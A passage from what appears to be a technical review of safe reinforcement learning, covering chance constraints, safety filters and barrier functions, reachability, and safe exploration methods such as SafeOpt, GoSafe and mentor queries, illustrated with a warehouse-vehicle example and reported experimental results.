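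In the almost-sure case, the agent can compute its current limit $\eta_h$ from the run so far before it acts. In the expected-cost case, the limit at step $h$ is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\eta_h]$, the average budget left under the policy $\pi$, so it depends on the policy. In general, no fixed schedule of limits can replace it. Suppose the total limit is 0.1. One policy has an expected cost of 0.1 at the first step and none at the second, and another has the reverse. A schedule that accepts both must allow 0.1 at each step, but then it also accepts a policy with a total of 0.2. The survey's result for expected costs is less useful in practice than the almost-sure one because designers can't write down the limits before they know the policy.

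A limit at each step can also leave the agent with no permitted action. If the remaining budget is 0.1 and every available action has a safety cost of 0.5, a violation is unavoidable. The 2023 paper by Wachi and colleagues handles this by assuming an emergency stop that resets the run. Their algorithm, MASE, estimates the cost of each action along with a margin of error, and permits only actions whose estimate plus margin fits the remaining budget. If no action qualifies, it uses the emergency stop and penalises the action that led to that state.

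Wachi and colleagues tested MASE on two Safety Gym tasks with a budget of 20 per run. MASE stayed within the budget in every run, including during training. CPO and a Lagrangian method exceeded it repeatedly, even after training converged, and Sauté RL, which also tracks the remaining budget, exceeded it in some runs. MASE ended with a lower reward than the other methods, which they attribute to cautious stops that limited exploration. The tests were simulated, and resetting a system is much easier in simulation than on Mars.

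### Counting unsafe steps

The survey's approximation of the joint chance constraint uses Boole's inequality, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \;\le\; \sum_h \Pr(\text{step } h \text{ is unsafe}) \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the average number of unsafe steps per run is at least the fraction of runs with a violation. If an undiscounted CMDP assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step and limits the average total cost per run to $\delta$, the chance of any violation is also at most $\delta$. Algorithms that limit this average can therefore enforce the whole-run definition of safety.

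The bound is loose when failures last many steps. Suppose the vehicle hits the wall on one run in 1,000 and stays pressed against it for 50 steps. The chance of a violation is 0.001, but the average number of unsafe steps per run is 0.05, which is 50 times higher. Certifying a chance of 0.001 through this bound would require the vehicle to fail on at most one run in 50,000. The extra caution reduces reward, and *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* derives bounds showing that an algorithm gets a better trade-off between reward and safety by working with the probability directly. Ending each run at its first violation would make the two quantities equal, but the agent would then collect no data on how to recover.

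Working with the probability directly requires a way to calculate how it changes when the policy changes slightly. *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the lack of a ready formula for this the main difficulty, and notes that earlier work used a bound instead. A suitable formula now exists:

$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{safe run}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}(\text{safe run}) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

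where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. In effect, learning makes the actions taken in safe runs more likely. But each run gives only a single yes or no, which says nothing about which of its hundreds of actions caused the failure.

### A test on a humanoid and a drone

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on realistic robots. Their method, RSGF-RL, starts each update with the step that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, would take. It takes that step if the estimated constraint allows it, and otherwise looks for the closest step that the constraint allows.

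They trained policies in simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone:

| Task | Safe set | $\delta$ | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid walking | Body at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, balanced over its feet | 0.1 | about 520 million |
| Humanoid squatting | Body at least 0.4 m high | 0.1 | about 590 million |
| Humanoid crawling | Body and head at most 0.2 m high | 0.1 | about 790 million |
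| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 0.05 | about 790 million |

The experiments used five random seeds per task and measured safety as the fraction of ten-second runs with at least one violation. RSGF-RL had a lower fraction than plain PPO on all four tasks. In squatting, it was safer than both CPO, which earned less reward, and a Lagrangian method, which earned very similar reward. PPO with a well-chosen penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as RSGF-RL, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task. The policies then ran on the physical robots with no further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. Mestres and colleagues don't report the number of hardware trials or their violation rate.

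The experiments did not train on the joint chance constraint itself. Mestres and colleagues found that it tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is so sparse, so they used the expected-cost version based on Boole's inequality. They also discounted costs, which worked better in practice but weakens the guarantee. By their formula, the chance of a violation is at most $\delta\kappa$, where

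$$\kappa = \frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^T}.$$

With the discount factor of 0.99 and the humanoid's 500 steps per run, $\kappa$ is about 30. The bound on the chance of a violation is then about 3, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. For the drone, with 1,000 steps per run, the bound is above 100.

The theory for the updates has a similar gap. It requires a number of sample runs that grows at least in proportion to the number of policy parameters. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 parameters, while training used 4,096 simulated robots at a time. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't meet this requirement and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The results are good evidence that the method reduces violations, but they don't establish that the robots meet the 10% and 5% limits.

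### Open challenges

Even those limits are far looser than systems working near people would need, and tighter limits are much harder to check. Estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 10% of that value takes about a million runs. A finished policy stays the same while engineers test it, but during training each update changes the policy and makes the old estimate out of date.

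Noise can make it impossible to guarantee safety with certainty. If the disturbance has a normal distribution, it can be arbitrarily large, so it could push the vehicle into the wall from any distance. The probability may be tiny, but it is never zero, so no policy meets Level III or an almost-sure ban on contact. Designers can assume that disturbances have a known maximum, as robust control does, or accept some probability $\delta$ of a violation over a limited period. The length of that period matters because the risk accumulates. With an independent one-in-a-million chance of a collision on each run, a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day has a 63% chance of at least one collision within 1,000 days.

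The stated probability also depends on the model behind it. Koller and colleagues say that reliable confidence intervals are impossible to guarantee for arbitrary unknown dynamics. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point, and set the width of the intervals with a factor

$$\beta = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{I_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

$\lambda$ describes the measurement noise, $I_n$ depends on how much can be learned from the data, and $B$ is an assumed limit on the complexity of the unknown part of the dynamics. Wachi and colleagues rely on the same kind of result in their 2023 paper, but their Safety Gym experiments used a deep Gaussian process, a more flexible model that the theorem does not cover.

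Reducing $\delta$ from 1% to one in a million raises $\ln(1/\delta)$ only from 4.6 to 13.8, so a very small $\delta$ requires only moderately wider intervals. But $\delta$ does not include the chance that $B$ is wrong. If friction changes more abruptly at a strip of ice than $B$ allows, the real chance of hitting the wall could be far higher than $\delta$.

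## Safety as always being able to avoid failure

### States with a way out

A vehicle ten centimetres from a wall at full speed has not yet violated any constraint, although a crash is already certain. Control theorists therefore call a state safe only if the system can still stay out of the failure set for ever. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define a safe set $\mathcal{S}$ by two conditions. It contains no failure states, and

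$$\text{for every } x_0 \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there are actions such that } x(t) \in \mathcal{S} \text{ for all } t \ge 0.$$

The second condition, which requires only that suitable actions exist, makes the set control-invariant. The set is forward-invariant under a particular policy if that policy keeps every run that starts in the set inside it.

Many sets meet both conditions. One is the set of states in which the vehicle is parked clear of the wall, since a parked vehicle can stay parked. However, a vehicle confined to that set could never make a delivery. The largest such set is the viability kernel, which contains every state from which failure can be avoided.

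*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr et al., 2019) gives the example of a spaceship hovering over a planet whose gravity is stronger near the ground. The ship has five possible states, and the fifth is a crash. In state 4, it has not crashed, but its thrusters can no longer prevent a crash. In state 3, exactly one action saves it. The viability kernel is therefore $\{1, 2, 3\}$.

### The stopping distance

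For the warehouse vehicle, the kernel depends on the stopping distance. Under full braking with deceleration $a$, a vehicle at speed $v$ travels a further $v^2/(2a)$ before it stops, so it can avoid the wall exactly when

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

Suppose the vehicle drives at 4 m/s and has a braking deceleration of 2 m/s² under its model, which implies a stopping distance of $16/4 = 4$ m. But the floor is dusty and the true deceleration is 1.6 m/s², so the vehicle needs $16/3.2 = 5$ m.

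At 4.5 m from the wall, the vehicle has violated no constraint, but it can no longer stop in time. It needs 5 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall at about 1.3 m/s. The model predicts that it would stop with half a metre to spare. The state is therefore inside the model's kernel but outside the real system's, and a record of past violations would not reveal the difference.

In more complicated systems, nobody can check every possible future one by one. Wang and colleagues use Nagumo's theorem so that they only have to check the boundary of the set. A closed set is control-invariant exactly when, at each point on its boundary, some action moves the state inwards or along the boundary. The vehicle is on the boundary when its distance equals its stopping distance. Full braking then shrinks both at the same rate, so the state moves along the boundary until the vehicle stops.

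### How a safety filter works

A learner doesn't have to know the safe set itself. A safety filter can sit between the learner and the machine. Wang and colleagues describe three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe, a monitor that checks proposed actions, and a rule for intervening. At each time step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the system safe after that action.
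3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it.

If the system starts in a state where the fallback works, each step leads to another such state, so the argument repeats for ever.

One common monitor is a control barrier function $h$, which is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, state the condition in a general form. With a constant $\alpha > 0$, a simple version is

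$$\dot{h}(x, u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$. The margin $h$ may shrink, but only slowly when it is small, and it may not shrink at all at the boundary.

For the vehicle, the spare distance $h = d - v^2/(2a)$ works as a barrier function. If the vehicle brakes at a rate $b$, then $\dot{h} = -v + vb/a$, and the condition becomes

$$b \ge a\Big(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\Big).$$

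With $v = 4$ m/s, $a = 2$ m/s² and $\alpha = 1$ per second, this gives:

| Distance to wall | Spare distance $h$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 6 m | Acceleration up to 1 m/s² |
| 8 m | 4 m | Constant speed or any braking |
| 6 m | 2 m | Braking at 1 m/s² or more |
| 4 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

The filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition:

$$u = \arg\min_{u'} \|u' - u_{\text{learner}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x, u') \ge -\alpha\, h(x).$$

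If the learner proposes to coast at 6 m, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead, but it leaves a proposal to brake at 1.5 m/s² unchanged. Dhiman and colleagues study systems in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly, and they point out that the condition is then linear in the action too. The filter can therefore find the correction by solving a quadratic program, which computers do quickly.

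The distance $d$ alone would not work as a barrier function. Its rate of change is $-v$, and the brakes cannot change the speed instantly, so by the time $d$ is close to zero, it is too late to brake.

A simpler filter lets every action through until the system reaches the boundary and then switches to the fallback. The vehicle would drive at full speed to the 4 m mark and then brake as hard as it could. Wang and colleagues describe this as the least restrictive kind of intervention in principle, but it can cause erratic motion when the learner repeatedly pushes the system back to the boundary.

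### Reachability, backup plans and shields

Barrier functions require someone to find a suitable $h$. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis computes one from the dynamics instead. It assigns each state the best achievable value of the closest approach to failure:

$$V(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; g(x(t)),$$

where $g$ is the margin that is negative in the failure set. States with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. With the distance to the wall as the margin, the vehicle at 4.5 m has $V = 0.5$ m in the model and $V = -0.5$ m on the real floor.

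A predictive filter simulates the proposed action followed by a backup plan, and checks whether the plan reaches a small region already known to be safe. This avoids computing a safe set in advance. For the vehicle, the backup plan is full braking and the known region is the set of parked states. The simulation must be long enough for the plan to reach that region. From 4 m/s the vehicle takes two seconds to stop at 2 m/s², so a filter that simulates only 1.5 seconds rejects that speed however far away the wall is.

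*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) summarises the trade-off between three methods. Reachability finds the largest safe set but scales poorly as the number of state variables grows. Barrier functions scale better but may give smaller safe sets. Predictive filters define the safe set only implicitly, by solving a planning problem as the system runs.

A shield, an idea from computer science, starts with a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. The vehicle's rule might be never to touch the wall and, after an emergency stop, to stay still until someone releases the button. Designers first divide distances and speeds into a finite number of cells. A program strikes out the forbidden cells, then repeatedly strikes out any cell where every available action might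 lead to a struck-out cell. Once a pass strikes out nothing new, the shield can block any action that might lead to a struck-out cell. This protects the real vehicle only if the cells capture how it moves. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from safety filters because filters work directly with the original, often continuous, states instead of a finite set of cells.

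### How learned error bounds enter

None of these methods helps at 4.5 m if the filter uses the wrong deceleration. A switching filter built for 2 m/s² would not intervene until 4 m. The barrier filter would command braking at 1.75 m/s², which the floor cannot provide.

The standard remedy is again to plan for the worst value in a learned range. If the learned range for the vehicle's deceleration is 1.5–2.1 m/s², the vehicle has to allow 5.3 m for stopping. If more data narrow the range to 1.58–1.62 m/s², it needs just under 5.1 m. With better knowledge, the filter can accept more states, but collecting the data safely is a separate problem.

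Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to several variables at once in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They predict the next state with a linear model and add a set that covers all the errors they allow for. An action is safe only if every possible next state lies inside a robust control-invariant set, one that the system can stay in despite those errors.

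Dhiman and colleagues use a probability in place of the worst case. They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process and require

$$\Pr\big(\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)\big) \ge p$$

at every moment until the next decision. This is less cautious, but $p$ applies at each moment separately, so it has the same weakness as other per-step limits.

### Stability as a meaning of safety

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) instead defines safety as staying in a region of attraction, a set of states from which the policy keeps the system inside the set and eventually brings it to a goal state. For example, a car should be able to return to normal driving in the middle of its lane after an exploratory action.

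They check this with a Lyapunov function $L$, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step lowers it,

$$L\big(f(x, \pi(x))\big) < L(x),$$

throughout a region where $L$ is below some level, the state moves "downhill" to the goal, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Because the dynamics $f$ are uncertain, they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the left-hand side. They test the condition on a grid of states, with an extra margin to cover the gaps between grid points.

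In a simulation, a neural network learned to balance an inverted pendulum. The motor was too weak to bring the pendulum back upright once it tilted past a certain angle, and the initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the estimated region of attraction had grown and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. However, the experiment used narrower confidence intervals than those in the theory. These hold with high probability for each state separately but not for all states at once, so the theorem's full guarantee doesn't apply to this run.

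Staying in a set and converging to a goal are different requirements. A drone that circles an empty room forever avoids failure without converging to anything. A robot arm might reliably return to its rest position but hit someone on the way, unless the region of attraction excludes collision states. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot whose route to its target is blocked. It can stay upright forever, so its state is in the viability kernel, but it cannot reach the target.

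Safety and stability can also conflict. Dhiman and colleagues put both into one optimisation problem and let the controller relax stability, for a penalty, when it cannot meet both, so safety always takes priority. A vehicle that delivers goods to many places has no single goal state to converge to, so stability seems better suited to tasks like balancing.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

"Provably safe" reinforcement learning usually combines a learner with a filter whose guarantee does not depend on what the learner has learned. A long-standing concern is that the filter prevents the learner from finding good policies. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen. They require the system to stay out of the failure set with probability one, and define a perfect filter as one that

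- always outputs an action that keeps the system in the largest control-invariant set, and
- leaves an action unchanged if it already does so.

A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with such a filter, and its final policy does as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, training with the filter produced no violations, and final performance was at least as good as without it.

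The theorem makes the strong assumption that a perfect filter exists. It also requires the system to stay in the safe set under every possible disturbance. The vehicle could not meet this requirement if its disturbances were normally distributed. But the result suggests that much of the reward lost in practice comes from unnecessarily strict filters.

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, try to make the filter less strict. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy to bring the system quickly to a small region that they have proved safe. The safe set consists of all states from which the backup gets there in time without failing:

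$$\mathcal{C}_T = \{x \mid \text{the backup reaches the safe region within time } T \text{ and avoids } \mathcal{F} \text{ on the way}\}.$$

A better backup policy makes this set larger. The method then trains the main policy with a filter that keeps it inside the set.

They tested it on a simulated wheeled vehicle and a simulated drone with ten state variables. In both tasks, the target path was designed to leave the permitted area. The vehicle had to follow a curve that swung 2.5 m to each side but stay within 1.8 m of the centre, and the drone had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling that was lower than the top of the loop. Each figure below comes from ten training runs with 1,000 test runs each. The first three methods are versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and the fourth is CPO. None of these four uses a filter.

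| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Drone: safe runs | Drone: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Predictive filter | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
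| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The theory predicts PS2-RL's 100% safety, since the filter knew the exact dynamics. The tracking errors are more informative. The learned backup more than halved the drone's position error compared with the hand-designed one. It also let the drone recover from 84% of the relevant states, up from 60%. In a separate test on the vehicle with a longer backup horizon, the learned backup's safe set covered 98% of the largest possible safe set on the slice examined.

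Among the other methods, the predictive filter failed in about 220 of 10,000 vehicle runs, while SAC with a large penalty, which has no guarantee, was safe in every vehicle run and exceeded the drone's ceiling by at most 4 mm. A test of 10,000 runs cannot distinguish a policy that never fails from one that fails once in a million, but a proof can if its assumptions hold.

On one graphics processor, training took about 4.6 hours for the vehicle and 13.4 hours for the drone, and each filtered decision took less than a millisecond.

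Walter and colleagues found more varied effects on reward. They trained three algorithms on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor, and running a household's battery and heat pump cheaply. One safeguard replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. The other, the "ray mask", pulled every action towards the centre of the safe set. The table shows average returns; values closer to zero are better. The SHAC algorithm computes gradients through the simulator.

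| Task | Algorithm | No safeguard | Nearest safe action | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

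The safeguards improved the average return in ten of the 18 comparisons and worsened it in six, though some of the differences could be noise. The averages exclude runs that failed to converge, which made up as many as three in ten for one combination.

One cause of the losses is that different proposed actions can lead to the same executed action. If the warehouse vehicle's filter requires braking at 1 m/s², then proposals of 0, 0.3 and 0.9 m/s² all have the same result, and the learner cannot tell which was better. Walter and colleagues added a small penalty for the gap between the proposed and executed actions. SHAC with the nearest-action safeguard then performed about as well as it did without a safeguard.

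On the pendulum, replacing unsafe actions with the nearest safe ones made training 4.5 to 5.1 times slower, and the ray mask made it 7.5 to 9.9 times slower. Walter and colleagues expect custom software to reduce these slowdowns.

### Open challenges

Model error remains the main weakness. Yun and colleagues assume known, deterministic dynamics and have not tested their method on hardware. Heim and colleagues instead learn, without a model, how many safe actions are available in each state. Their method gives no guarantees until these estimates converge, so they recommend it for systems where failures are damaging but not critical.

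A filter may also help a system recover after a model error. The predictive method in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* brings the system back to its safe set from a larger region around it. This is useful if the designers left some room between the safe set and real danger. It can't help the vehicle at 4.5 m, because no action would.

The second obstacle is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, it has 10,000 points for the vehicle's distance and speed, but $10^{20}$ for a drone with ten variables. Neural networks can approximate the reachability value function for larger systems, and Oh and colleagues list walking robots, air traffic control and car racing among the applications. But an unverified approximation does not provide the exact function's guarantee. PS2-RL avoids the grid by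 simulating its backup policy, though ten variables is still few for a robot with many joints.

Most of the theory also assumes accurate sensing. Dhiman and colleagues assume that state measurements are free of noise, and Berkenkamp and colleagues need the full state to be observable. If the warehouse vehicle's sensor shows 4 m/s when the true speed is 4.2 m/s, the stopping distance at 2 m/s² is 4.4 m rather than 4 m. A reading that is a tenth of a second old adds another 0.4 m. Designers can add a margin for errors of known size, but if an attacker controls the sensor, the error may exceed any such margin.

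Actuator limits make barrier functions harder to design, because the condition may require more than the machine can do. Backup-based filters avoid this problem, since the backup action always satisfies their condition. A barrier function can also leave some of the machine's abilities unused. In the drone experiment, the barrier-function filter could adjust only the thrust, because tilting the drone affects its height less directly. The filter's position error was about six times that of PS2-RL.

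A filter can be safe and still too cautious to be useful. A vehicle that must assume it can brake at only 1.6 m/s² on every floor starts braking at 5 m even where 4 m would be enough. The shape of the safe set can add to this caution. Walter and colleagues use symmetric sets because they are quick to compute with, but the symmetry can exclude safe actions. But a filter that allows the whole viability kernel lets the system reach states where only one action prevents failure. Heim and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of safe actions at every step, which leaves room for imprecise control but rules out some states that are technically safe.

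## Safe exploration without irreversible mistakes

A safety filter can permit more once it knows the warehouse vehicle's braking deceleration more precisely, but the vehicle has to collect the data that narrow the range. Some researchers therefore treat safety as a property of how a system gathers information. A system explores safely if it learns what it needs without causing certain kinds of harm on the way. They define that harm in three main ways:

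- No violations: every trial meets every constraint, including the first trial.
- Returnability: the system can get back to a known safe state.
- No catastrophe: the system avoids irreparable harm, and may ask a mentor for help.

Suppose the warehouse has a ramp that is too steep for the vehicle to climb. Driving down it violates no constraint, but the vehicle can't get back up. A light bump against the wall does violate a constraint, but the vehicle can reverse and continue. If a mentor is available, the vehicle can query an operator about the ramp instead of driving down it to learn where it leads.

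### Being able to return

The guarantees for most exploration algorithms assume ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel object in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. For example, a helicopter that crashes while learning to fly cannot take off again on its own.

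They require instead that the agent could still get home if someone recalled it. The agent starts at a home state $s_0$ and explores with an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a recall time $T$, when it switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. It doesn't know the true dynamics $P$, but it has a belief $\beta$, a probability for each possibility. The outbound policy is safe at level $p$ if some return policy satisfies

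$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets from } s_T \text{ back to } s_0 \mid P, \pi_o, \pi_r\big)\Big] \ge p.$$

Moldovan and Abbeel show why three simpler definitions fail:

- A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because safety can depend on how often the agent uses them. If crossing a patch of sand carries a 1% risk of getting stuck for good, five crossings meet a level of 0.95 and six do not.
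- It is not enough that a way back exists. There may be two equally likely maps with a different way back on each, and the agent may not know which map is right.
- Planning with the average of the possible dynamics can be badly wrong. Suppose a rover can either always climb a certain slope or never climb it, with equal probability. The average model gives it a 50% chance at each attempt, so it predicts that the rover will get up eventually.

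Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter, efficiently checkable condition that subtracts a penalty wherever the dynamics are uncertain. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, but some safe policies don't meet it.

They tried this in a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so many descents were irreversible. They measured exploration by how much the uncertainty (entropy) of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps:

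| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore does not always reduce learning when mistakes are irreversible, though the best result here came with a requirement that allowed a 30% chance of losing the rover.

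Returnability does not rule out damage that leaves the system able to move. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines returnability with a safety constraint and tests the method on simulated Martian terrain. With only the safety constraint, the rover quickly reached a state with no safe path to its next target. The method was also unsafe when it considered only returnability, and it treated every state as reachable. The combined method explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach.

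### Certifying neighbours with SafeOpt

SafeOpt aims to meet the strictest definition of safe learning, which allows no constraint violations in any trial. It tunes a policy's parameters by trying one setting per run, without a model of the dynamics. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2023) set out the assumptions and steps in *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm*. Let $a$ be the parameters and $g(a)$ the constraint value, which must not fall below zero.

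1. Start from a set $S_0$ of parameters known to be safe.
2. Run one of them and measure the reward and the constraint value, both with some noise.
3. Compute a confidence interval for $g$ at each setting. The lower end, $l_n(a)$, is the pessimistic bound after $n$ trials.
4. Add every neighbour that must be safe even if the constraint worsens as fast as it possibly can. With a maximum slope $L$, the new safe set is
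$$S_n = \big\{a' \mid l_n(a) - L\,\|a - a'\| \ge 0 \text{ for some } a \in S_{n-1}\big\}.$$
5. Choose the next trial from the safe settings that might beat the best reward so far or might enlarge the safe set. Among these, take the one with the widest confidence interval.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle always begins full braking 4 m from the wall, and the parameter is its approach speed. The constraint value is the gap left when the vehicle stops. The designers know that 2 m/s is safe, and they believe that each extra 1 m/s shrinks the gap by at most 2 m.

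A few trials later, the vehicle has reached 3.6 m/s, where the pessimistic bound on the gap is 0.6 m. Every speed within $0.6/2 = 0.3$ m/s must then be safe, so the vehicle may try 3.9 m/s. If the true deceleration is 2 m/s², the gap at 3.9 m/s is about 0.2 m, so that trial is safe. But the pessimistic bound there might be only 0.04 m, in which case the vehicle may increase its speed by only another 0.02 m/s. The steps get shorter as the vehicle approaches the true limit of 4 m/s.

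If the assumptions hold, the probability that every trial meets the constraint is at least $1 - \delta$. As with the Gaussian-process guarantees of Koller and colleagues, $\delta$ is the chance that the confidence intervals are wrong, and it does not grow with the number of trials.

SafeOpt normally computes its intervals with a Gaussian process, which requires computation that grows with the cube of the number of data points. In the 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which requires much less computation. The two versions had explored the safe region about equally well after 410 runs on a simulated seven-jointed robot arm.

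### Reaching separate safe regions with GoSafe

SafeOpt can't cross a gap between two safe regions, because every new setting must be close to one it has already certified as safe. A walking robot might be stable at a slow shuffle and at a brisk stride but fall at the speeds between them. If SafeOpt starts with the shuffle, it will never try the stride.

Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get round this by watching the state during each run. SafeOpt treats a run as a black box and can't intervene once it has begun. GoSafe can interrupt a run, so it can try settings that it has not certified. It works in three stages:

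1. It runs SafeOpt from the normal starting state.
2. It tries certified policies from other starting states, and so learns from which states each policy can keep the system safe. These policies become backups.
3. It tries settings from anywhere in the parameter space. If the state reaches the edge of the region where a backup works, the backup takes over.

When an uncertified setting completes its run without an intervention, GoSafe adds it to the safe set and uses the first two stages to explore around it. The backup works like the fallback in a safety filter, but GoSafe learns it from trials without needing a model.

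GoSafe has the same safety guarantee as SafeOpt. It is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that policy stays inside the region covered by the backups, which is a weaker guarantee than the phrase "global optimum" suggests. If the best policy passes through states from which no backup can recover the system, GoSafe interrupts it every time and never establishes that it is safe.

### Generalized safe exploration

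SafeOpt assesses the safety of whole runs, but a learner that continually adjusts its policy needs a rule for each action. Wachi and colleagues (2023) define the generalized safe exploration problem as maximising reward while keeping the cost of every action, with probability one, within a limit that may change from step to step. The agent learns each limit only when it reaches that step. The condition applies throughout training, so it defines safe exploration and not just a safe final policy.

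This definition is the almost-sure formulation with a changing limit from the later survey by Wachi, Shen and Sui, so it also covers fixed limits and total budgets. The 2023 paper also treats a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states as a special case, but the survey groups that limit with expected costs. The survey's grouping seems more accurate, since a low average still allows some runs to enter unsafe states. The definition does not cover ordinary CMDPs or chance constraints.

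The paper's algorithm, MASE, penalises actions that lead to an emergency stop. Early in training the margins of error are wide, so many stops are false alarms, and a heavy penalty for each would teach the agent to avoid harmless states. MASE therefore divides the penalty by the remaining uncertainty, which keeps penalties small while uncertainty is high, and revises old penalties as its estimates improve.

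### Asking for help

An agent that can learn about an action only by trying it cannot tell whether an untried action is excellent or disastrous. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore let the agent ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation.

At each step $t$, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and chooses an action $y_t$. Let $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding it over all $T$ steps is the product of these values, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor, whose policy is $\pi^m$:

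$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink to zero, which still allows a thousand serious mistakes in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to shrink to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, and the agent to ask for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

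In general this is impossible. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. In one version of the proof's construction, each wrong guess has on average only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000, whereas the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

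The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary, catastrophe-free setting. (Formally, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of behaviour a class can reproduce.) The algorithm for this case is short:

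1. With a small probability, ask the mentor anyway, and give less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answer.
2. Otherwise, pick a candidate policy at random according to the weights.
3. If the mentor has previously chosen that policy's action in a similar enough situation, take it. If not, ask.

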